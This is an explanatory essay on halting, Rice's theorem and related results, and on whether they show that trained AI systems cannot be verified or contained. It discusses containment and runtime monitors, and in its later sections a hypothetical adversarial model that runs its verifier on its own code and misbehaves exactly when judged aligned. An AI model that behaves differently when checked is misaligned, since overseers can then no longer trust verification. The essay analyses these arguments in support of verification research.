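# Computability limits on predicting and modelling learned software, and what statistical training changes

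## What do the classical theorems say about predicting programs?

Computability theory studies which questions a mechanical procedure can answer. Its founding results date from the 1930s, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer. The best known of them prove that, for some classes of question, no procedure gives the right answer every time, however long it runs. Many of these questions are about programs, such as whether a program will ever stop, whether it will ever print a certain symbol, or whether two programs always produce the same output.

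Such questions now matter in practice because of neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from numerical optimisation on data rather than from instructions written by a programmer. People who deploy a neural network want to know what it will do next and whether it could ever do something they would regret. The classical theorems limit what anyone can know about this, but the limits are narrower than their reputation suggests and depend a good deal on the theorems' exact wording.

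### Programs, machines and decidable questions

Proving something about every possible procedure requires a definition of a procedure. Alan Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, derived one by reducing a human clerk's calculations to their simplest steps. A Turing machine has a tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol, and is always in one of finitely many states. Its program is a fixed table that lists, for every combination of state and scanned symbol, which symbol to write, which way to move along the tape, and which state to enter next. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* adds two numbers with only four working states. It writes the number n as n + 1 strokes, so 3 and 4 are blocks of four and five strokes, separated by a gap. The machine fills the gap, erases two strokes at the left, and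 stops with a block of eight, which represents 7.

Since the table is finite, one can spell it out in letters and turn the letters into a number. Turing did this for a machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately forever and got a number with 47 digits. A program is therefore also data that another program can take as input. Turing used this to design a universal machine, which reads the description of any machine from its tape and reproduces that machine's behaviour step by step. An ordinary computer is a universal machine with limited memory.

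A function is *computable* if some algorithm, given any input, finishes and returns the function's correct value. A class of yes-or-no questions is *decidable* if one algorithm answers all of them correctly. For example, "Is n a prime number?" is decidable because an algorithm can check whether any smaller number greater than 1 divides n.

Turing's definition puts no limit on tape or time, so if no Turing machine can do a task, no ordinary physical computer can do it either. The Church–Turing thesis is the further claim that Turing machines can compute anything that a step-by-step method can compute. Nobody can prove it, because "step-by-step method" is an informal idea, but mathematicians have shown that several quite different definitions of computability pick out the same functions, and nobody has found a counterexample.

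### Why no program decides halting

A program halts on an input if its run ends. The halting problem is to find one algorithm that takes the code of any program and any input, and always correctly determines whether the program halts or runs forever on that input. The algorithm receives the complete code, so the difficulty is not due to missing information about the program.

Christopher Strachey (1965) told readers of *The Computer Journal* that Turing had once given him the proof of impossibility in a railway carriage, and that he had promptly forgotten it. He had assumed it must be long. It takes a few lines. Suppose that somebody offers a program H as a solution. Anyone can then write the following program around it:

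```
D(p):
    verdict = H(p, p)
    if verdict is "halts":  loop forever
    otherwise:              stop
```

D takes a program p as input. It runs H to determine what p would do given its own text as input, then does the opposite. A program can take its own text as input, as when a word-counting program counts the words in its own source file.

When D runs on its own text, its first line computes H's verdict on that run. If the verdict is "halts", D loops forever, and if it is "runs forever", D stops. The verdict is wrong in both cases, and H has no other verdict to return, so H fails on this run. The argument doesn't depend on how H works, so it applies to every candidate.

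D is a *counter-predictive program*, one that receives a prediction of its own behaviour and does the opposite. The proof uses *diagonalisation* on an infinite table with a row for each program, a column for each program's text as input, and "halts" or "runs forever" in each cell. D does the opposite of each entry on the diagonal, so it differs from every row in at least one column. But if H existed, D would be a program and would have a row of its own, so H cannot exist.

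Most textbooks credit this result to Turing's paper, although the word "halt" does not appear in it and Turing designed his machines to run forever (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024, *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*). He proved that no machine can decide whether a given machine will go on producing digits without end, or whether it will ever print a given symbol. The printing question is essentially the halting problem, since one can make any program print a special mark just before it stops. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument about stopping in 1952, and Martin Davis coined the phrase "halting problem" in 1958. In *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, Boyer and Moore (1982) used a theorem-proving program to check a proof that the problem is unsolvable, after supplying the definitions and lemmas themselves.

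Halting is easier to confirm than non-halting. If a program halts, running it will eventually show this. Some endless runs can also be detected, because a machine that returns to an earlier configuration (the same state, tape and position) must repeat the same cycle forever. Hamkins and Nenu attribute the whole difficulty to runs that neither halt nor repeat. They describe a program that searches for larger and larger twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two. If there were only finitely many such pairs, the program would keep testing new numbers forever without returning to an earlier configuration.

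A predictor can avoid all errors if it is allowed to answer "don't know". For example, it might run a program for a million steps and answer "halts" if the program stops, "runs forever" if a configuration recurs, and "don't know" otherwise. The theorem rules out a predictor that answers "halts" or "runs forever" for every program and is always right.

### Rice's theorem

H. G. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that nearly every question about what programs do is undecidable, as the halting problem is.

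The theorem concerns *semantic properties*, which depend only on what a program does and not on how its code looks. Write f_p for the function that program p computes: it maps each input to the output of p, and has no value where p runs forever. A property is semantic if any two programs with the same function either both have it or both lack it. It is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. Rice's theorem in its modern form is then a single sentence: no algorithm decides, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial semantic property. (Rice's own version is about the set of outputs that a program lists. Textbooks usually state it for functions.)

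"Returns 0 on every input" and "prints the word *delete* on at least one input" are semantic properties. "Contains a loop" and "is longer than a thousand lines" are properties of the code and can be checked by reading it. "Halts within five steps on input 0" depends on how the program gets to its result, since a slower program could compute the same function. The theorem therefore does not cover it, and it can be checked by running the program for five steps.

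The proof turns any decider for a semantic property into a decider for halting. Take the *delete* property, and suppose that a program S could always detect it:

```
halts(a, i):
    write the text of a new program t, where
        t(x):  run a on input i, discarding any output
               then print "delete"
    return S(t)
```

If a halts on i, then t gets past its first line and prints *delete* on every input, so S returns "yes". If a runs forever on i, then t never prints anything and S returns "no". The procedure only writes t's text and passes it to S, without running t. It would therefore decide the halting problem, which is impossible, so S cannot exist.

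The same argument works for properties other than *delete*. We take any program b that has the property and make t finish by behaving like b. This requires that a program that never outputs anything lacks the property. If such a program has it, we apply the argument to the opposite property.

Rice considered programs that, unlike t, finish on every input. Even for these, there is no general method for judging the set of their outputs, nor is there one for programs whose every loop has a limit fixed before it begins. A small change to t shows why. Let t(x) run a on i for only x steps, then print *delete* if a has halted by then and *fine* if it has not. Every run of t now finishes, but t prints *delete* on some input exactly if a halts on i. Deciding whether t ever prints *delete*, which is a question about infinitely many inputs, is therefore as hard as the halting problem. Finding what t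 prints on any single input, such as 50, is now easy because we can run t on it.

### The order of the quantifiers

The halting theorem states that for every predictor there is a program on which it fails. People often remember it the other way round, as though there were some program on which every predictor fails. In symbols, with H ranging over predictors and D over programs together with their inputs, the theorem is

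∀H ∃D: H fails on D

and the misremembered version is

∃D ∀H: H fails on D.

The misremembered version is false because, for any one program and input, some predictor gives the right answer. The run either halts or does not, so either a predictor that always returns "halts" or one that always returns "runs forever" is correct. We may not know which, and neither predictor deserves any trust, but one of them is right about this run. The same holds for any finite collection of programs and inputs, because some table lists all the right verdicts and looking up a table is an algorithm. Undecidability can arise only when a class contains infinitely many cases.

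When a predictor H fails on its adversary D, its designer can add a special rule that gives the right verdict on D. The repaired predictor, H′, still fails on a new adversary, D′, which is built around H′. Another repair can handle D′, and the process continues forever because each repair fixes the last adversary but leaves the new predictor with one of its own.

A single program can have an undecidable halting problem if it can take infinitely many inputs. Hamkins and Nenu note that Davis defined the problem for one fixed machine at a time. If that machine is universal, its inputs can encode all other programs, so no predictor is right about it on every input. The inputs on which a predictor fails depend on the predictor, and no single input makes all of them fail.

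Rice's theorem has the same form. Rice explained that it means no general method can extract any information about a set from a program that lists it, then added: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." Writers who cite the theorem as a barrier to AI safety sometimes omit this qualification.

### Prediction with a deadline

Users usually want to know what a program will do within a given number of steps, T, rather than whether it will ever halt. The *bounded* halting problem, which asks whether a program halts within T steps, is decidable because we can run the program for T steps and check whether it has halted.

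Running a program for T steps shows whether it halts within T steps, but not in advance. Diagonalisation also rules out any method that always gives the answer substantially earlier. Suppose a method B correctly determines, for any program, whether it halts within T steps, and always finishes well before step T. We can then build a program that applies B to its own text, which it can obtain by a theorem of Kleene's. If B answers that the program halts within T steps, the program keeps running until step T has passed. If B answers that it does not, the program stops at once, before step T. B is wrong in either case. A correct method must therefore take about T steps on the program built from it in this way, so that the program has no time left to act on the answer.

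The diagonal argument holds even if B studies the code and finds a shortcut instead of simulating it. *Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain* (2026) relies on the narrower premise that simulating k steps takes at least k steps, and concludes that a machine limited to T steps cannot certify its own halting at step T. *A Turing test for free will* (2013) applies the diagonal argument to "deciders", programs that must output yes or no within T steps, and concludes that any general technique for working out their decisions must sometimes take longer than the deciders take. The exact threshold depends on details such as how many steps it takes to reverse a verdict.

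A variant in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) allows the predictor to abstain. Let A be a deterministic system that never returns a false verdict. Then for every T there is a program that does not halt within T steps, and if A runs on it for at most T − c steps, where c is a fixed constant, A can only return "don't know". A person who trusts A can prove in a few lines that the program does not halt within T steps. Any definite verdict from A would have been wrong, so A gave none, and the program therefore kept running. The paper presents this as a gap between such systems and human reasoning. But A is at a disadvantage here because the program contains A, and the person's advantage is the premise that A is never wrong. A second program given that premise could print the same proof just as fast.

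*On the computational complexity of algorithms* (Hartmanis and Stearns, 1965) began the larger body of theory to which these observations belong. Its time hierarchy theorem shows that machines given more time can answer strictly more questions. In the form now standard, for any reasonable time limit f(n) on inputs of length n, some question can be answered in time proportional to f(n) log f(n) but not in time that grows more slowly than f(n). For instance, some questions can be answered in n² steps but not in n. The proof again builds a machine that reverses the answers of all the faster ones, and the logarithmic factor covers the extra time needed to simulate them while counting their steps. It follows that no tool can take an arbitrary program and deliver its result in a tenth of the steps.

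The classical theorems concern the worst case, and some programs are easy to predict. For example, a program that counts to a billion and then prints 7 takes a billion steps to run, but its output can be predicted in a moment. For most useful software, nobody has proved whether such a shortcut exists.

Prediction takes even more computation when a question covers many possible runs. *Many bounded versions of undecidable problems are NP-hard* (2022) considers machines that may choose between several moves at each step. Deciding whether some sequence of choices makes such a machine halt within n steps is NP-complete. It is therefore among the hardest problems whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly, and every known general method for solving these problems takes exponential time in the worst case. Each run is short, but the number of possible runs doubles with every two-way choice, or with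 every unknown bit of a user's input.

### What a learned program is

A *learned program* starts from an architecture, which is a formula with blanks for numbers. In a neural network, the formula consists of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable coefficients called weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple rule such as replacing negative values with zero. A small network may have a few dozen weights, while a large language model has many billions.

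People do not choose the weights by hand. They choose a loss, a formula L(w) that measures how far the outputs under weights w are from the desired outputs on a body of data. Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. It computes the direction in which L rises fastest, written ∇L(w), and moves the weights a little the other way:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

where η is a small number that fixes the size of the step. After a great many repetitions the developers stop and keep the weights. The loss scores behaviour on the training data. What the network does on other inputs follows from the architecture and the final weights, and nobody wrote it down anywhere.

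A learned program includes both its weights and the code that runs them. A language model's network takes a text as input and produces a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Ordinary software then picks a token, often with some randomness, appends it to the text and runs the network again, until a stop token appears or the text reaches a length limit. One pass through a network of this kind takes a fixed number of operations, so it always finishes. Without a length limit, though, the loop continues until a stop token appears, which may never happen. Whether "the model" will halt, or will ever produce a certain sentence, therefore depends on the network and the loop together.

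### Four prediction tasks

A bank might use a small network that reads ten whole numbers from a loan application, each between 0 and 999, and outputs "approve" or "refuse".

*Single-run prediction* means saying what a program will do on one given input, such as whether a network will approve a particular application. Running a copy of the program gives the answer, so the classical limits matter here only if the program may never finish or if the answer is needed before a run would finish.

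*All-inputs verification* means establishing that a program has a property on every permitted input. For example, the bank may want to know that a higher income, with everything else unchanged, never turns an approval into a refusal. This question is decidable by brute force because the number of possible applications is finite. But there are 10³⁰ of them, and running the network on each would take about thirty trillion years at a billion applications a second. A usable method therefore has to reason about the weights and cover many inputs at once. If a program accepts inputs of unlimited length, brute force cannot check every input, and Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all such programs.

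*Average-case estimation* means estimating how often a program shows some behaviour when inputs come from a stated distribution. For example, if the network is run on a random sample of a thousand applications like last year's, the share it refuses will usually be within about three percentage points of the true share for all such applications. No theorem in this section rules this out, because the estimate is allowed to be wrong about individual cases. The estimate also provides no information about an applicant unlike anyone in last year's files.

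*Self-prediction* is a system's forecast of its own future output or choice. The loan network cannot make one, but a language model can. For example, a user can ask it whether its answer to the next question will be longer than a hundred words, and then ask that question. The forecast may still be in the text that the model reads when it answers. If so, the model can do the opposite of what it predicted, as D does in the halting proof, or make the forecast come true by adjusting the length of its answer.

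## Can training produce a system beyond the reach of algorithms?

The classical theorems are about programs, and one might doubt that a neural network is a program in the relevant sense. Nobody writes a trained network's rules the way a programmer writes those of ordinary software, and often nobody can state them after training. If the theorems apply only to rules that somebody wrote, they might not cover a system that learned its behaviour.

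The halting proof makes it doubtful that training can produce a system beyond the reach of algorithms, because its program D does the opposite of what any predictor H predicts, however H was made. A trained system could escape the theorem only if training included an ingredient that no algorithm could supply. The candidates are the learning procedure, random numbers, weights with infinitely many digits, and the data.

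### Turing's learning machines

Turing was among the first to propose machines whose rules nobody had written. In a 1947 talk in London, the *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine*, he imagined giving the computer he was designing instructions that could modify themselves. After a while, the instructions might have changed beyond recognition and still produce useful results, perhaps more efficiently than before. He compared such a machine to a pupil who goes well beyond what the master taught.

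In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) turned the idea into a plan to write a simple "child" program and educate it, rather than program an adult mind. The education would rely partly on reward signals, which make recent behaviour more likely to recur, and punishment signals, which make it less likely. He described learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher. Gradient descent is a search of this kind, with the loss function replacing the teacher. Turing expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", yet still able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent.

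Turing did not think that learning removed the limits he had proved. In the lecture he considered the objection that no machine can sort the provable formulas of certain logical systems from the unprovable ones, whereas a mathematician would keep looking for new methods of proof. He replied that mathematicians make mistakes, and that a fair comparison would let the machine make them too. "If a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent," he said, adding that the theorems put no limit on the intelligence of a machine that may err. But a program can be fallible without training, so a hand-written program that guesses is also outside the theorems' scope.

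### The learning procedure

In 1950, Turing also addressed a paradox about learning machines. A machine's rules should describe completely how it will react, whatever its history, yet learning seems to change those rules. He answered that the basic rules stay fixed and learning changes only a lower layer of rules that hold for a time. He suggested the Constitution of the United States as a parallel. In a neural network, the architecture and the formula for updating the weights stay fixed while the weights change.

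Training is therefore a program too. Its inputs are the data and a seed, a number from which the computer generates the initial weights and the order of the examples. Each update is a finite amount of arithmetic on numbers with a fixed number of digits, and training stops after finitely many updates. If Train(data, seed) stands for the final weights and Run(w, x) for the output of a network with weights w on input x, then

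Run(Train(data, seed), x)

is a single algorithm that leads from the data, the seed and x to the network's output.

Training determines which function a network computes, but the function is computable in any case, because the finished weights are a finite list of digits and a program can contain any finite list. This holds even though two training runs with the same data and seed often end with slightly different weights. Parallel chips can add the same numbers in different orders, and the rounding errors depend on the order. If the order is recorded and treated as another input, a run that follows it is repeatable.

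### Random numbers

Numbers generated from a seed only look random. Turing noted earlier in the 1950 paper that an observer cannot normally tell a machine with a random element from one that bases its choices on the digits of π. But a computer can also draw on physical noise, which may follow no algorithm.

Turing's reasons for recommending a random element in learning machines were practical. Suppose we want a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. We can try 51, 52 and so on, or try numbers at random until one works, as 81 does. Random search needs no record of earlier attempts and doesn't have to work through a long stretch without solutions. A systematic search would still find the same number eventually.

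De Leeuw, Moore, Shannon and Shapiro asked in 1956 whether a machine with a random device can do anything that is impossible for every machine without one. They proved that if a program that tosses a fair coin computes a function with any positive probability, then some ordinary algorithm computes the same function. No ordinary algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, so a program that tosses a fair coin has zero probability of getting all the answers right. For example, a program that guesses each answer by a coin toss gets the first k right with probability 2⁻ᵏ, which approaches zero as k grows.

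To see why, suppose that a random program R has a one per cent chance of printing every value of a function f correctly. The successful sequences of coin tosses then have positive probability, and by a theorem of Lebesgue's such a set must fill almost all of some small region. In other words, there is a finite opening sequence of tosses, s, after which R succeeds with probability above two-thirds. The following algorithm has s built in:

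```
f(n):
    for t = 1, 2, 3, ...:
        run R for t steps after s, on each of the 2^t
            possible continuations of the tosses
        if more than half of them print the same value for n:
            return that value
```

More than two-thirds of the continuations eventually print the right value, so at some t more than half have printed it. Fewer than a third ever print a wrong value, so no wrong value can reach a majority. The algorithm therefore computes f without coin tosses.

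The proof shows that s exists but not how to find it, and the algorithm takes exponential time. The 1956 paper states that its results are about infinite sets and sequences and do not apply to speed or to finite tasks. Randomness may well make a computation faster.

The theorem concerns a function chosen in advance, such as the correct halting verdicts. Phillips, in slides about the paper titled *Computability and Probabilistic machines*, finds the conclusion nonsensical because a fair coin tossed forever will almost certainly produce a non-computable sequence. A machine that copies its tosses to its output does print that sequence, but its probability of printing any particular sequence chosen in advance is zero, and a second run would print a different one.

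The one exception is a coin whose probability of heads, p, is a non-computable number. A machine can estimate the digits of p by counting heads, and so can list sets that no deterministic machine can list. One machine in the slides uses 100ˢ tosses to estimate the s-th binary digit, so the tenth digit takes 10²⁰ tosses. The extra power comes entirely from information stored in p, which raises the question of whether weights could also store such information.

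### Weights with infinitely many digits

Siegelmann and Sontag (1994), in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, proved that a certain kind of neural network can do more than any Turing machine. Their networks are recurrent, which means that the neurons' outputs feed back into the network at the next time step. The number of neurons is fixed, and neuron i updates its value by the rule

xᵢ(t+1) = σ( Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + Σⱼ bᵢⱼ uⱼ(t) + cᵢ )

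where xⱼ(t) are the neurons' current values, uⱼ(t) are the inputs, and a, b and c are weights. The function σ replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. Inputs and outputs are strings of zeros and ones, but a neuron can hold any value in between.

If every weight is a rational number (a fraction of whole numbers), these networks can compute exactly what Turing machines can, at comparable speed. (Other architectures, including those of language models, match a Turing machine only under further conditions.) If even one weight can be any irrational number, these networks can answer every class of yes-or-no questions about finite strings, including the halting problem, in time that grows exponentially with the length of the string.

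In polynomial time they can answer exactly the questions in a class called P/poly. These are the questions that an ordinary polynomial-time algorithm can answer when it is also given a string of extra information. The string can differ for each input length, but it must be the same for all inputs of that length, and its size may grow only polynomially with the input length. P/poly does not contain every computable problem, but it does contain some undecidable ones, such as a version of the halting problem in which each program's number is written as a row of strokes.

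A single real number can store infinitely many answers. For example, its k-th digit can be 1 if the k-th program halts and 0 if it does not. A network with this number as a weight can read the digits one by one and answer any halting question. Siegelmann and Sontag use a more efficient code. For every input length, there is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that gives the right answers for that length. They write the descriptions of all these circuits one after another as the base-9 digits of a single weight, using only even digits to keep different codes clearly separated. A network of roughly a thousand neurons finds the circuit for its input's length and simulates it. Changing the weight makes the network solve a different problem.

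On a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, Martin Davis, who had coined the phrase "halting problem", called this work misleading. Davis (2002), in *Precision and Turing-computability*, pointed out that the networks compute computable functions of their weights, so "non-computable inputs produce non-computable outputs." With computable real weights, he added, they could do no more than Turing machines. Costa (2002) replied that the networks' inputs are finite and ordinary, and that the real finding is that the networks match P/poly exactly. He said he was not claiming that anyone could build such a machine. Davis answered that the weights are in effect inputs, and that he objected to the claim to go "beyond the Turing limit", not to results with time bounds.

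Costa's defence holds for the mathematics, but it doesn't support the idea that training escapes the theorems, because training would first have to produce a weight that contains the answers. *Computational Power of Neural Networks* (Balcázar, Gavaldà and Siegelmann, 1997) also supports Davis's diagnosis. It showed that what the networks can compute in polynomial time grows in steps with the amount of information in their weights, from rational weights at one end to unrestricted real weights at the other.

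Precision is a further obstacle. Only a number of digits proportional to T can affect the result of a run of T steps, so for any run that finishes, some network with rational weights would give the same result. Siegelmann and Sontag compare the weights to physical constants such as the stiffness of a spring, which rational numbers could replace over any finite stretch of time. Cabessa and Strozecki (2023), in *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks*, report that analog noise reduces the power of such networks further, to that of finite automata (machines with a fixed number of states and no tape) or even lower.

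Computers typically store each weight of a trained network in 32 bits or fewer, so the weights are rational numbers. With exact arithmetic and endless training, a weight could converge to a non-computable number, because an algorithm can produce a sequence of rational numbers with such a limit. But training always stops after finitely many updates, when the weights are still rational.

No experiment could confirm that a device had a non-computable weight. Davis argued in *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation* (2006) that no finite amount of data can distinguish a computable sequence from a non-computable one. However many correct answers the device has given, a lookup table could give the same ones.

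### Answers in the data

Training data come from outside the computer, so they might contain answers that no algorithm could have generated. For example, a training set could list programs with correct halting verdicts, and a large enough network could memorise them. Valmari notes in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (2013) that a finite table of correct verdicts exists for programs up to any given size, but every halting tester fails on infinitely many larger programs. Somebody would also have to find the correct verdicts before adding them to a training set.

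A network that never stops learning has no final training set, but it would still need an endless stream of non-computable data to exceed this limit. Cabessa and Strozecki describe a line of work on networks whose weights change while they run, which match the power of networks with real weights even when each weight only switches between two values. The model allows any infinite sequence of changes, including non-computable ones. If gradient descent computes the changes from data that an algorithm could generate, the network and its training together are still an algorithm. Even with a non-computable stream, the network would have received only a finite part of it at any given moment, and a program could contain that part.

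### How long a halting tester must be

A finite program can decide halting correctly only for programs up to about its own length. Suppose that H is m bits long and gives the right verdict on every program of up to n bits. To keep things simple, the programs take no input. We can then write:

```
E:
    e = the text of E
    if H(e) is "halts":  loop forever
    otherwise:           stop
```

H is wrong about E for the same reason that it was wrong about D. E consists of H and a few fixed lines, so its length is m + c bits, where c does not depend on H. (E obtains its own text by Kleene's theorem. In a language that stores text compactly, it needs only one copy of H, which it can both read and run.) If n were m + c or more, H would have to be right about E. Therefore

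n < m + c.

For a learned program, m includes the weights. A billion 16-bit weights take up two gigabytes, so a network of that size cannot give correct verdicts on all programs much longer than that. The limit is lower if the training code, data and seed together are shorter than the weights, because E can contain these instead and repeat the training before running the network. Longer training hardly raises the limit, since E only needs to include the number of updates. Data generated by a program add at most that program's length to m. Only new information from outside can raise the limit substantially.

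A tester can come very close to this limit by using K, the number of programs of up to 100 bits that halt. There are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ such programs, and a table recording whether each one halts would need one bit per program, whereas K has at most 101 binary digits. The tester runs all the programs in parallel until K of them have stopped, and the others will then run forever.

Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic Algorithms for Halting Problem and Optimal Machines Revisited*, prove that K cannot be compressed much further. In any programming language whose programs are about as short as possible, the shortest program that prints K for programs of up to n bits is about n bits long, even if it is given n. A tester that is correct for all programs of up to n bits must therefore contain about n bits of information that a much shorter program could not generate.

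A two-gigabyte network is large enough to store K for programs of up to about 16 billion bits. But K would be useless in practice, because the tester has to wait for the slowest program that halts, and that wait grows faster than any computable function of the maximum program length.

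## What does undecidability over all programs imply about one trained model?

A trained network is a program, and no algorithm answers every question about what programs do. Several writers have concluded that nobody can ever show a trained AI system to be safe. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI system is a program.
2. "Never harms anyone" is a non-trivial semantic property, since it depends only on what a program does, and some programs have it while others lack it.
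3. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm decides for every program whether it has this property.
4. Therefore no algorithm decides for every AI system whether it is safe.
5. Therefore nobody can show that one given AI system is safe.

Step 2 needs an exact definition of harm, which nobody has, but we can assume one for the sake of argument. Step 4 follows only if AI systems are as varied as programs in general. Rice's theorem implies nothing about a narrow class, such as all the versions of a bank's loan network that training could produce. Step 5 moves from all systems to a single one, which requires a premise that the earlier steps don't supply.

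### The harming problem

The best-known version comes from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. A superintelligence is a hypothetical system far more intelligent than the most gifted humans. Let R be its program, and let D be its input, the state of the world. The *harming problem* is to decide, for any R and D, whether running R on D will harm humans. The *containment problem* is to block R if it would do harm and allow it to run otherwise. The proof uses a short program:

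```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on input I
    HarmHumans()
```

T can be any Turing machine, but it cannot affect the outside world by itself. The routine HarmHumans() does some harm and then finishes. HaltHarm therefore harms humans if and only if T halts on I, so an algorithm for the harming problem would also solve the halting problem.

Like the halting problem, the harming problem is undecidable only because the program can run for an unlimited time. If the run had a time limit, a simulation would show whether the program causes harm. For a system that interacts with people, the simulation would also have to include those people. That is a far greater obstacle in practice, but it is not a limit on computability.

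The proof also assumes that the controller must decide before the run begins. A monitor could instead execute HaltHarm one instruction at a time and stop it when the next instruction is HarmHumans(). This prevents the harm without predicting whether T halts. Real harmful actions are not labelled this way, so a real monitor would have to recognise them, which is a different problem from predicting whether T halts. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites the theorem as a limit on judging actions at runtime, but the proof is about judging whole runs in advance.

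A checker that approves only the programs it can prove harmless never approves a harmful one, though it will also withhold approval from some harmless programs. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that in practice we must accept an error rate that may be tiny but is never zero, which is too strong if the checker may withhold approval in this way.

### A system that might run any program

Alfonseca and colleagues get from all programs to one superintelligence by assuming that it can simulate a universal Turing machine, that its possible inputs include everything such a machine can execute, and that its language contains HarmHumans(). This addresses the gap before step 5, because a single program that accepts infinitely many inputs can have an undecidable halting problem. If R runs whatever program it finds in D and lets that program call HarmHumans(), no algorithm can decide for every D whether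 R will do harm.

But we can easily tell that this R is not safe on all inputs, because D may consist of the single instruction HarmHumans(). The ability to run any program also does not by itself make a system dangerous. Suppose R runs every program it receives in a sealed environment without access to HarmHumans(). R is still universal, but by the paper's own reasoning it is harmless, since an isolated Turing machine cannot hurt anyone. The undecidability therefore depends on what R allows programs to do as well as on its ability to run them.

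The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge replied a month after the paper came out. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) argues that Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, whereas engineers study particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable, and researchers have proved that much larger programs, including an operating system, meet their specifications. CSER compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof.

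CSER also rejects the added assumption, because designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper could carry out any program, but people choose their calculations for a reason. CSER concedes that complex systems may still be unpredictable in practice, and considers this a serious source of risk.

CSER is right that the theorem does not cover particular programs. But its suggestion about subroutines is harder to apply now that AI agents write and run their own code. Such an agent chooses its programs for a purpose, as CSER expected, but its designers cannot list them in advance. A guarantee would have to come from restricting what the programs can do, as in the sealed environment.

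### A model that runs its own verifier

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, reach the same impossibility more directly. They assume a judge J, a program that takes an input and a model's output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. A verifier V is supposed to determine, for any model, whether J would accept the model's output on every input.

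The adversarial model M′ is a counter-predictive program, like D in the halting proof. It runs a copy of V on its own code. If V returns "aligned", M′ gives an unacceptable output on at least one input. If V returns "misaligned", M′ gives only acceptable outputs.

M′ works only because its builder had V's code. If a network's weights were final before anyone wrote V, the network cannot have been designed around V. It might later receive V's code as input, for instance by downloading it, but a verifier could still judge the network correctly. For example, a model might accept any verifier's code, run that verifier on the model itself, and misbehave if the verdict is "aligned". Such a model misbehaves when it receives a trivial verifier that approves everything, so it is misaligned, and a verifier that rejects it is correct.

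### Is a trained network an "arbitrary" program?

CSER's reply relies on what engineers know about their own programs, but they understand trained networks less well. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, grants that one can fully verify a noughts-and-crosses program from its source code. But he argues from the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution for that would also handle the easier cases. Today's networks lie somewhere between the noughts-and-crosses program and the superintelligence.

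In the theorem, "arbitrary" means only that the claim covers every program, and a finished network is one particular program. The everyday sense of "arbitrary", not chosen for a reason, fits the network's weights quite well. The designer chose the architecture, but gradient descent set the weights, and usually nobody can explain why a given weight has its value.

CSER advises engineers to write code in a form that makes it easier to verify. Someone who writes a sorting program knows what each step is for. If each pass moves the smallest remaining item to the front of the unsorted items, then after k passes the k smallest items are in order, and this observation is most of a proof that the program works. Gradient descent produces weights without any such explanation.

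Designers can still prove anything that holds for all possible weights. Melo and colleagues give the example of a network that estimates how likely it is that an image shows a cat. If its last step maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, its output will be in that range whatever happens in training. The bank could similarly require every weight between the income input and the approval score to be zero or positive. If each neuron only replaces negative values with zero, a higher income can then never lower the score. The bank can prove this before training begins, though the restriction may make the network less accurate.

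Most of the properties people want to know about in a network depend on its trained weights, so they can only be proved after training. Rice's theorem does not rule out such proofs. The work required depends on the architecture and the property.

### Why a single question is always decidable

"Is this network safe?" is technically decidable, as is the question of whether one particular program halts on one particular input, because either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer. This doesn't help in practice, because decidability doesn't require anyone to know which of the two programs is right.

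For one particular model we want a justification, such as a proof from accepted axioms, but undecidability implies that a true claim about a program may have no such proof. For any fixed set of axioms that a program can list and that proves only truths, there are particular programs, some of them quite small, that never print *delete* although this cannot be proved from the axioms. If every program that never prints *delete* had a proof of this fact, we could settle the question for any program by running it on more and more inputs for longer and longer while also listing all possible proofs. Eventually we would find either a run that prints *delete* or a proof that no such run exists. Rice's theorem rules out any such method.

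The bank's network cannot be one of these. It has 10³⁰ possible inputs, so any true statement about its outputs can be proved by listing its output on each one. That proof would be far too long for anyone to produce, and the open question is whether a short one exists. A true statement about a language model running in a loop with unlimited memory may have no proof at all. But undecidability doesn't show that any given model is among the unprovable cases, so step 5 still does not follow.

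### Building in the guarantee

Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems from a finite set of components that provably have a desired property, combined only in ways that provably preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems. They therefore do not conclude that safe AI is impossible. Their main example of such a property is halting. A network with finitely many layers must halt if each layer halts.

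They add that once a system is sure to halt, its other properties become decidable. This is true if every input is exactly L bits long, because one can check all 2ᴸ of them, but not if inputs can be any length, because Rice's result also covers programs that halt on every input.

Their more practical suggestion is a filter that applies the judge J to every output of a model M:

```
Filtered(i):
    o = M(i)
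    if J(i, o) is true:  return o
    otherwise:           return a stock reply that J accepts
```

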